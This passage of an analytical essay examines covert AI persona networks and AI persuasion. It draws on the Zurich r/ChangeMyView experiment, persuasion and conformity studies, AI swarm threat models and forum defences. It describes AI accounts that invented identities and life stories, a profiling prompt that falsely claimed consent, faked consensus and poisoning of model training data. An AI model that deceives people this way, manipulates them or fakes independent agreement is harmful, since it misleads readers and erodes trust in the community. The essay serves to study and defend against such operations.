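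| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

Tailoring comments to a guess about who the poster was made almost no difference to how persuasive they were. The model trained to fit in with the community was the least persuasive, which would be a problem for an operator who wants personas to blend in. But the training may not be the reason, because that condition used only one model, while the generic and personalised comments came from a mix of three.

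#### What the rates leave open

A poster can award a delta without abandoning their opinion. In an example from the draft, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of in-demand subjects gave one for helping them consider "factors that I previously ignored". Nobody checked whether posters still held their new views a week later. The deltas also come only from the person who started the thread, so they don't show whether the comments persuaded the many others who read it.

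People who post on r/ChangeMyView are also unusually open to persuasion, since they have asked for counterarguments. This affects the human comments too, so it can't explain the gap between 3% and 17%. But it makes 17% a poor estimate of how persuasive AI comments would be on a forum where people haven't asked for counterarguments.

The comparison with human members has other problems. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, points out that the prompt allowed the models to invent a persona and past experiences. One account described the immigration history of an invented wife's family. The result might therefore show that making up a life story helps a writer argue better, whether the writer is a person or a model. Each AI comment was also the best of 16 drafts, and few human members write that many.

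Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, object that the study did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the accounts it persuaded may have been other language models. The deleted posts are a serious gap because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but kept only the 478 that nobody later deleted. If unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their threads, the persuasion rates for the remaining posts are too high.

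We can put a limit on that error. If the three conditions were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. Even if none of the comments on deleted posts had persuaded anybody, the overall rate would be about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. So the models probably outperformed the average member, but the draft's "three to six times" doesn't reliably measure how much better they write.

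### Who noticed the accounts?

According to the draft, members "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Their silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subreddit restricts what members may say about each other, and some may have had suspicions they could not post. When the moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April, they had to explain that discussing the fake AI accounts in that thread would not break Rule 3 (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

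The moderators did not catch the accounts either. They learned about the experiment in March, when the researchers wrote to tell them.

Reddit's own systems did much better. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts (62%) within the first two weeks, which let them keep posting but hid their posts from everyone else. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a spokesperson said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, since a filter can flag an account as suspicious without identifying its purpose.

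The bans came so early that the accounts can't have posted much by then. Technical signs, such as how someone registered the accounts or logged in, are therefore more likely to have triggered the bans than the writing, though this is a guess. Another 13 accounts were not caught this way and kept posting for months.

Those 13 accounts apparently made a combined 10 to 15 posts a day in a subreddit that gets about 7,000. That is roughly one post in 500, so members had little chance of seeing a pattern. A small independent forum has fewer posts for such accounts to hide among, but it lacks filters like Reddit's, which were the only safeguard that worked here.

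The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The researchers' draft covers fewer, perhaps because the experiment was still running when they wrote it.

### The case against the experiment

The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Their rules ban undisclosed AI content, and the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had reviewed a plan to use "values based arguments". According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

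The committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt used to profile posters, which falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

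The Zurich researchers defended their study by arguing that people behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators don't ask for consent. The first point is sound. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion without harming anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions. OpenAI's method is clearly more ethical, but it can't show how an unsuspecting poster would respond. The Zurich study could have shown this, but its comparison with human members is so flawed that the result is rather uncertain, and people unknowingly gave up their privacy and trust for it.

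The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Researchers elsewhere disagreed, and the research team eventually apologised and said it had permanently stopped using the data. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots and, if they don't, whether the community can still serve its purpose. A commercial persona network would damage trust in the same way once members discovered it, even if it had changed no opinions.

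### Invented experience

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, with a median length of 226 words. In 43% of the comments, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession or membership of an ethnic group. Nearly all included claims of authority. Three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% relied on personal experience, but only 4% cited formal credentials.

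The preference for experience over credentials matters for expert forums because members can check a degree more easily than an anecdote about a rival database.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI comments differed sharply from human ones, with more appeals to authority and more disagreement. But their human figures come from earlier studies, not from the same threads. They found disagreement in 93% of the AI comments, though the subreddit's rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it.

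A language model assigned all the labels. The authors checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. They measured how often the accounts invented a past but did not test whether this or any other tactic helped earn deltas.

### Conversations people agree to have

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers know who is taking part and can measure opinions before and after. In a 2025 study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 900 people had short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details such as the participant's age and politics, the odds that the participant would agree more with it after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without those details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

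Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a much better chance. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and the best persuader in the group won £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

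| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The models' main advantage was the amount of information they supplied. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A typical conversation with a model contained about 37 fact-checkable claims. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

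A persona on a forum faces a similar limit, because an account that immediately answered every question with 300 words would attract suspicion. But the limit is looser than in the experiment, because forum comments can be long, as those on r/ChangeMyView were, and nobody expects an immediate answer. Even a model restricted to human speed was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and far more persuasive than an operator could expect a cheap copywriter to be.

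An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, also suggests that information is what makes AI-written arguments persuasive. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation had a much smaller effect, as it did on r/ChangeMyView. A study by Salvi and colleagues suggests that personalisation matters more, but it was much smaller. An operator therefore probably gains little by studying each reader's history.

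#### Do the effects last?

In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the debating and canvassing studies rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect among these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A lasting change of two points from one conversation is still notable. But the effect in the first few weeks may matter more to a vendor, because an engineer who chooses a database soon after reading a recommendation may be stuck with it for years, even if the enthusiasm fades.

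A separate experiment tested whether models can change what people do as well as their opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. These were real decisions, but giving away pennies is very different from spending an employer's money.

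### Arguments made in passing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open persuasion with hidden persuasion. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used a chatbot built for the study for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

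Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a basic income, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason is that four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. But low exposure explains only part of the difference. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. Among people who received the arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068,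 still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey, and persuasion fades. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14, about two fifths of the effect of an open conversation. This figure is only a rough guide because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the data, and those people may differ from the rest.

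On a forum of 500 people, a shift of 1 percentage point is five members and a shift of 21 points is 105. The six personas' effect could be closer to either figure, depending on who is reading. A regular who skims the thread without needing a database is like someone whose chatbot mentions basic income while helping with a household budget. The newcomer who asked which database to use is more like the posters on r/ChangeMyView, where single comments persuaded some people who had asked for replies. The personas would therefore probably have most of their influence on the few people the vendor cares about, those about to choose a product.

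The chatbot study is only a partial analogy for persona networks, because its participants knew they were talking to a machine. A persona pretends to be a fellow engineer, and five other personas may back it up, which could add an effect that a single chatbot doesn't have.

#### Hiding the machine and hiding the motive

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that telling readers a model wrote an argument does not necessarily make it less persuasive. Disclosing the intent to persuade seems to work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, an AI label alone did not make people more aware that somebody was trying to persuade them. Adding a statement that the chatbot intended to persuade them did, and reduced persuasion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

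If this applies to forums, a persona network gains more from hiding its sponsor than from hiding its use of a language model. Members of the database forum might not care that a model had helped write a post, but they would probably discount a recommendation if they knew the vendor had paid for it.

### Are experts harder to persuade?

The evidence on whether experts are harder to persuade is thin, and most of it comes from members of the public with varying knowledge of a subject. There are good reasons to expect that they are, since experts know more counterarguments and have usually formed an opinion already.

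*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026) studied how personalised AI advice affects decisions. People who rated their own expertise lower said the AI had influenced them more, and their choices also suggested they were more susceptible. Eder et al. suggest that such people have fewer grounds for contesting a case once an AI has arranged the evidence to suit them. The finding was exploratory, and self-rated expertise partly measures confidence.

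Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each participant knew about the issue beforehand. The models were more persuasive than humans in both groups, by 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge and 5.4 points among those with more. The lead may have been smaller among knowledgeable people because they resisted the models or because they responded better to humans, so the difference alone doesn't show resistance to AI.

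Neither finding shows how a database engineer would respond to a recommendation for a database. Someone who knows slightly more than average about immigration policy is not comparable to an engineer who has repaired broken databases for fifteen years. The engineer can weigh an argument against direct experience and may have to work weekends after a bad decision.

On the other hand, professional knowledge is narrow. An engineer who knows one database thoroughly may know nothing about a new competitor, and people ask for recommendations because they don't know the answer. A forum's best experts might dismiss the six posts immediately without the newcomer ever hearing about it, so the members who most need protection are those who came to learn from the experts.

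Researchers could run a fair test with participants' consent. They could warn working engineers that some posts might be misleading, have them read threads written for the study, and then ask them to choose between two unfamiliar products. They could then measure whether years of experience affected the engineers' choices.

### Claims that readers can check

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor judges of accuracy. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. The total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of true ones did.

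The 2025 *Science* study found that the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An operator who optimises personas for persuasion may therefore produce more false statements without intending to.

Expert communities have a better defence than survey participants, who had 15 minutes, no colleagues to ask and little reason to look anything up. A forum thread stays online for years, so if one member runs a benchmark and finds that a persona's figure is wrong, later readers can see the correction. Sinan Can Demir, the student who challenged the false accounts at myNetwork, similarly ran the suspicious code instead of continuing to argue about it.

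But checking takes much longer than writing. If each claim takes two minutes to check, the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take 74 minutes, and even the 12 from the slowed-down model would take 24. Volunteers will check a claim that matters or looks wrong, but they are unlikely to check a friendly comment that mentions in passing that a product is fast.

Checking figures also won't expose a persona whose only false claims are about its own past. A sceptical member can ask how much data the writer moved and which settings they used, but a capable model could invent plausible answers.

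## Can several false accounts shift a group's opinion?

A single persona can give readers arguments and invented experience. Several personas can also make readers think that most of the group agrees, and people often treat agreement as evidence. In experiments, apparent agreement sometimes changes what people say and how they vote. The best-known studies of Russian false accounts, which cover Twitter and national politics, found no measurable change in political opinions. Nobody has run a comparable study in a small expert community.

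### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers in *Science*, gives the fullest account of the danger. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm is a highly automated persona network. The six personas on the database forum have the first two features and little need for the other three.

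The argument is that varied personas join different communities, adopt the manner of each, and like posts that support their operator's view. Readers see apparently unconnected people agreeing, and adjust their own opinions to what their peers seem to think. Some then repeat the view, which adds genuine voices to the false ones. Andrea Baronchelli, one of the 22, says in *AI swarms could fake public consensus, quietly distort democracy*, from City St George's, that the risk has shifted "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms".

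It is reasonable for readers to trust a product more when several people independently recommend it, and a persona network exploits this by faking the independence. Suppose an engineer who has used a good database recommends it 60% of the time, and one who has used a bad database recommends it 30% of the time. Each independent recommendation then doubles the odds that the database is good. If six independent engineers comment and all recommend it, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, and a reader who started at 50% should now be over 98% confident. If one contractor wrote all six posts and would have praised the database regardless, the posts provide no evidence of its quality and the reader should still be at 50%.

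Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, and their article argues from cited sources rather than reporting a new experiment. Another co-author, a computer scientist at Indiana University, describes some supporting work in an essay republished by Stuff, a South African technology site. His team simulated false accounts that used different tactics to influence an online community, and infiltrating the community was by far the most effective. On social media, infiltration means persuading people to follow the accounts, while on many forums it means registering.

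Schroeder and colleagues also list migration to smaller communities among the trends that might reduce the harm. Migration would help only if the operators stayed on the large platforms.

### Attention, trust and demand

Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. They made a similar case with Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Their central point is that text was never scarce. A false post has no effect unless somebody sees it, and voters already see more messages than they can absorb. People also rely on a few trusted sources, and a model can improve a post's wording without making its author more trustworthy. People who consume false stories mostly seek them out, so extra supply changes little unless there is unmet demand.

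Evidence from advertising suggests that mass persuasion usually has small effects. In one experiment that *Don't Panic (Yet)* describes, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were each shown an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on general-election choices. Commercial advertising has a slightly larger effect. Across several hundred estimates, a 1% increase in a brand's advertising budget typically raised its sales by about 0.1%.

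Those numbers should discourage a software vendor, but they describe adverts, whose viewers usually know that somebody paid for them. The limits are also looser on a small forum, because members skim every thread and tend to trust anyone who sounds competent, and a newcomer who asks which database to use already wants a recommendation. Simon and Altay concede that AI-written content could matter more where few messages circulate, although they doubt that it would beat authentic content even there.

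Their argument holds up better for the forum's established members, whose opinions about databases may be as settled as most voters' opinions about parties.

### False votes and wrong answers

A single false upvote can raise a comment's final score. In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave 101,281 new comments on a social news site a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote over five months. Compared with untouched comments, those with a false upvote were 32% more likely to get an upvote from the first person who saw them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. A false downvote also attracted further downvotes, but other users corrected it with upvotes, and the final scores were about the same as for untouched comments.

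The researchers found herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none in economics, general news or information technology. Information technology is the closest of these topics to a database forum, so the result is mildly reassuring, though there may have been an effect too small to detect. The study also measured votes, and a person can upvote a comment without believing it. On a forum that sorts comments by score, a false upvote would still bring the comment more readers.

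In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards worth a dollar, each with a short compliment or a note that the user had won a lottery. The awards came from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. Across 2,442 cases, including a control group that got nothing, no type of award led people to post more. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them post less, but this may be chance because the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons. They also excluded specialist subreddits and measured activity, not opinion. The experiment suggests that a stranger's praise has little influence, but it didn't test what happens when several strangers agree.

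#### Conformity in a room

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of his accomplices had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. People judging alone almost never made a mistake, and participants facing one accomplice still nearly always answered correctly. They answered wrongly about 14% of the time against two accomplices and about 32% against three. Larger majorities had little further effect.

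That result is worrying for small communities, because three false accounts are easy to create. But Asch also found that a single ally who gave the right answer was an effective remedy. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a study of conformity in language models, cites the same finding from human research, that even one challenger significantly reduces the pressure to conform. One regular who writes "we tried this and it lost data" may therefore weaken that pressure considerably, even when outnumbered.

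Asch's participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately. Many of those who went along aloud had evidently not changed their minds and only wanted to avoid standing out. A forum reader is in a more private position, since nobody notices a member who reads a thread and says nothing. But a newcomer can't see how a database will behave in two years, so other people's agreement is more informative to them than it was to Asch's participants, who could see the lines for themselves.

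The majority's apparent identity also matters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) summarises a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in which the rate of wrong answers rose from a baseline of 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. Personas would therefore gain influence by passing as fellow engineers, and would probably lose it if members took them for salespeople.

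### Groups of AI agents that agree

Recent experiments replace the accomplices with language models. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Every group heard the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed.

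When a single agent disagreed with participants, their opinions moved 0.16 points away from its position on a six-point scale. When three agents divided the same arguments among themselves, participants' opinions moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position. Five agents produced no larger shift, and more participants in that group rejected the arguments. Participants who faced several agents also reported more pressure to agree.

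This study is the most direct evidence that dividing one case among several speakers makes it more persuasive. The result is striking because participants had been told that the speakers were AI, so they had little reason to treat them as independent witnesses. But each group contained only about 30 people, and on one of the two topics the number of speakers made no significant difference. The study needs a larger replication before anyone relies on its effect size.

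In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In the third, one opposed at first, and the other two agreed but then changed sides one after the other. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them throughout, and least when only one did. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Choosing a database is partly a factual question, so it is closer to the kind on which people were more vulnerable to unanimous opposition.

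Three opponents probably also made more opposing points than one did, so this study separates the effect of numbers from that of content less cleanly than the one by Song and colleagues. Its written interviews are more useful. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred that somebody had coordinated them, and became more attached to their original opinion. Some distrusted the agents that agreed with them, calling them "yes-men". Others grew suspicious when an agent changed sides without explaining why. A clumsy network may therefore strengthen opposition to the product it praises.

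#### Who adopts whose words?

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a group's habits over a longer exchange of 40 rounds. In each round, random pairs of participants described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's description. The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the descriptions had become by the end.

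| Share of AI agents | Agreement in the final round, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

Groups with few agents settled on human descriptions, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups that were 75% agents settled on the agents' descriptions, such as triangles and squares. At proportions in between, people and agents favored different descriptions and the group agreed less. Even when agents were a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the words in its final vocabulary. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents starting with similar descriptions, because they ran on the same model, and changing their wording less than people did.

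When the researchers told the agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' influence on the group's concepts, relative to its vocabulary, more than doubled. Accounts that stick to their own wording could therefore shape how a community talks about a subject while making it harder for members to agree.

These results don't measure belief, because the players had no stake in the shape's name and adopting a partner's phrase was a good strategy. The six personas would also make up 20% of thirty active accounts, a share that falls between those tested in two conditions with opposite results.

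A closer test would hide which participants were AI and give all the AI participants the same goal. Researchers could adapt the method in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), which places 25 participants in a grid. Each participant sees some neighbours' opinions before revising their own, but isn't told whether those neighbours are human. Recruiting engineers and asking them about software would make the test much more like an expert forum.

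### Three false voices among eight

False accounts can change the majority opinion in a thread even if no real member changes their mind. Suppose eight members of an open-source project discuss a proposal, with five against it and three for it. If an operator uses three false accounts to support the proposal, the thread will show six accounts for it and five against.

| What happens | Voices against | Voices for |
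|---|---|---|
| The original discussion | 5 | 3 |
| Three false accounts join and nobody leaves | 5 | 6 |
| Two opponents fall silent and two false supporters replace them | 3 | 5 |
| Three opponents fall silent and three false supporters replace them | 2 | 6 |

If false accounts that are in favour replace two of the opponents in a group of eight, a vote of five to three against becomes five to three in favour. Replacing three opponents makes it six to two in favour. The eight original members are still five to three against, but the missing opponents may be on holiday, bored with the argument or no longer involved in the project.

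The example shows that a few accounts can reverse the visible majority, but not that they can persuade anyone. Whether the reversal matters depends on how the project makes decisions. A maintainer who weighs the arguments may ignore the count, but one who asks whether there is "rough consensus" may accept the proposal even if no opponent has changed their mind.

Beliefs could change later. A member who reads the thread next month will see six people in favor and two against, and may reasonably infer that most of the project's members agree with the six. The two remaining opponents may also decide that further argument is pointless. Asch's results suggest that the last vocal opponent matters far more than one voice in eight, because that person makes it easier for others to disagree.

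### What happened to people who saw real operations?

The best-known exposure study, published by Gregory Eady and colleagues in 2023, concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran false American accounts during the 2016 presidential election. The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign and identified which posts from Russian influence accounts could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. Users saw far more posts from news organisations and American politicians than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

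Schroeder and colleagues accept this result but argue that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. This is a fair point, since a survey of political attitudes is a poor test of whether it succeeded. They also argue that AI can remove the limits of cost and speed that the agency's human staff worked under, which is a prediction about newer operations.

The study's null result is good evidence against a large effect on the average voter, but much weaker evidence about the few people who saw a great many of the posts. One percent of its 1,500-person sample is only 15 people, too few to reveal much about the most exposed.

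In a 2020 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues looked at people who had interacted with the agency's accounts, a stronger form of contact. They followed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and found no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. Those who interacted most tended to be committed partisans already.

Accounts run by researchers have sometimes changed people's opinions or behavior. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes an earlier experiment by Bail and colleagues in which conservatives became more extreme after a bot showed them content from the other side. It also describes a 2017 experiment by Kevin Munger, whose bots replied to people who had posted racist tweets. Bots with certain profiles reduced the racism. These results suggest that false or automated accounts can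 influence people, but that they can also push people away from the views they present, and that the effect can depend on who the account appears to be.

#### Later work measures spread

More recent studies of influence operations have mostly measured how far content spreads. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* reconstructed how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 British election. It found that coordinated accounts had limited influence when the number of other users they reached directly was compared with the most they could have reached from the best possible positions in the network. In a separate analysis of 19 networks from state-backed campaigns, the false accounts in several of them were at least as well placed to spread content as the most central users.

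The second result comes from a simulation in which every account that receives a message has a fixed chance of passing it to each of its contacts. It measures how useful an account's position is for spreading a message, regardless of the message's content.

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies' analysis of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that the typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers each got 17 to 22 reactions per post, some of them from other false accounts. The company's models had an average precision of 86%, so perhaps one in seven of the flagged accounts was misidentified. Even so, that error does not easily explain the large gap between a few successful accounts and thousands of ignored ones.

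These accounts halved their output over the period while using more images and more languages. If writing text had been what limited operators, they should have posted more once text became easier to produce.

### Views, engagement, belief and decisions

Arguments about persona networks often go wrong by treating one outcome as a stand-in for another.

| Outcome | What an investigator might count | What the count leaves open |
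|---|---|---|
| Views | How often the six posts appeared on a screen | Whether anyone read or trusted them |
| Engagement | Votes, replies and shares | Whether the operator supplied them, or people replied to object |
| Belief | Opinions of the product before and after | Whether anyone acted on the change |
| Decisions | Purchases, accepted code, new maintainers | Whether persuasion was the cause |

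Suppose that 400 of the forum's 500 members see the posts, ten vote for them, eight come to think better of the database, and one buys a $50,000 licence. The campaign reached most of the community when measured by views, but failed when measured by engagement. Average opinion hardly moved, because only 1.6% of members changed their view. But the vendor earned back the cost of the posts many times over.

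A survey would probably miss a shift of 1.6 percentage points. If 200 randomly chosen members answered, the margin of error would be about 5 points, even after adjusting for the forum's small size. The survey might also not include the buyer.

Most networks that leave opinion unchanged have presumably left decisions unchanged too, so a survey that finds no shift in opinion is no reason to assume a hidden success. An investigator who suspects one could ask recent buyers what they read before choosing, or check whether sales rose among people who had visited the forum. Such evidence would be better than a view count or an opinion poll, though the vendor may be the only one with the sales records.

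### Effects that opinion surveys miss

People can give in to pressure without being persuaded. The strangers who pressed XZ's maintainer to share control only needed him to become tired enough to accept help, whether or not he thought they were right. Schroeder and colleagues describe a political version, in which thousands of personas harass a journalist or academic, who withdraws from public life before anyone establishes that the critics were fake. A volunteer with a day job may give up much sooner than a journalist or academic would.

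A network may also influence people who never visit the community. The moderators of r/Biohackers suspected this when sellers' posts seemed aimed at AI search tools. Schroeder and colleagues describe a slower route, through the text that companies use to train models. They point to the Pravda network, which duplicates pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of domains. Its websites attract few human readers, which suggests that the articles are meant for software.

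Chatbots cite Pravda sites, but the reason is disputed. According to The Soufan Center (2026), researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern attribute this to gaps in credible information, not to deliberate manipulation of the models. A niche product could be vulnerable because of similar gaps. If only ten threads anywhere discuss a particular database, six planted posts could be a large part of what a search tool finds, whether or not the operator meant to influence search tools.

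Members may also lose trust in one another once they know such networks exist. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people will accuse genuine users of being bots, sometimes to discredit them, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it causes confusion.

The earlier calculation shows how quickly suspicion destroys the value of honest agreement. Six independent recommendations took a reader from 50% to over 98% confidence in the database. Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one contractor wrote all six, and that a contractor would be equally likely to promote a good product or a bad one. The probability of seeing six positive posts is

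0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.142 if the database is good

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.101 if it is bad

The posts now multiply the odds by about 1.4, raising the reader's confidence from 50% to 59%. Even a 1% suspicion would limit it to 84%. The reader would be just as doubtful of six real engineers who had tested a good database and recommended it.

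## What can communities, platforms and AI providers do?

The volunteers who run an expert forum can decide who joins, what new members may do and how the group settles questions, but they can't read an operator's prompts, and many can't see login records. Most of the evidence about such rules comes from communities that were trying to keep out spam or careless AI writing. Nobody has published a test of them against a persona network on an expert forum.

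### Entry limits and vouching

Many forums restrict new accounts until they have been active for a while. A member of a forum for the programming language Haskell explained in *Restrictions on postings by new users* that newcomers reach the first level of trust by opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes on them. These are the default settings of Discourse, a common forum program. Software could meet all three conditions in ten minutes, so the restriction stops little besides crude spam.

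Human review is stricter. The forum of the Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile, used to let anyone post immediately. After a rise in bot spam, its staff announced in *New user permissions and availability of posts* that a moderator would have to approve each newcomer's first five posts. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, reviews every first comment and then limits new users to three comments a day and one post a week. It also restricts users whose posts attract many downvotes, as *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* describes. Under the Rubin forum's rule, a forum with 100 newcomers a year would have at most 500 posts to approve, which is manageable, but a persona that began with five sensible questions would pass.

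Limits on voting burden newcomers less than limits on posting. In the earlier example of an open-source project, three false accounts reversed the visible majority on a proposal. If only accounts older than six months counted, the original majority would stand. However, operators can wait, as Jia Tan did at XZ. They can register accounts this year for use next year.

Vouching ties a newcomer to somebody who already has a reputation. *Vouch*, by mitchellh, is a tool that lets open-source projects do this, and the terminal program Ghostty uses it as an experiment. Each project keeps a list of usernames in a text file. Its collaborators add people by writing "vouch" in a discussion and block them by writing "denounce", and the tool can automatically close proposed code changes from anyone who isn't on the list.

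Projects can also accept one another's lists, so that known contributors don't have to start again. But then a maintainer fooled by one persona lets it into every project that trusts the list, and one unfair denunciation can shut a person out of all of them. Much also depends on who can vouch. If every member can vouch for two newcomers a year, one persona can become three after a year and nine after two. If only a few maintainers can vouch, the operator has to fool one of them for each new persona, as Jia Tan probably would have done with months of good patches.

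#### The cost to newcomers and pseudonymous experts

Strict entry rules also keep out people an expert forum needs. Suppose 100 accounts join the database forum in a year, two of them personas, and a new rule deters half of each group. The forum loses 49 genuine members to stop one persona. The real ratio may be worse, because a paid contractor has more reason to put up with a delay than an engineer with one question. Even the Haskell forum's light restrictions drew a newcomer's complaint that they weren't "a welcoming restriction strategy".

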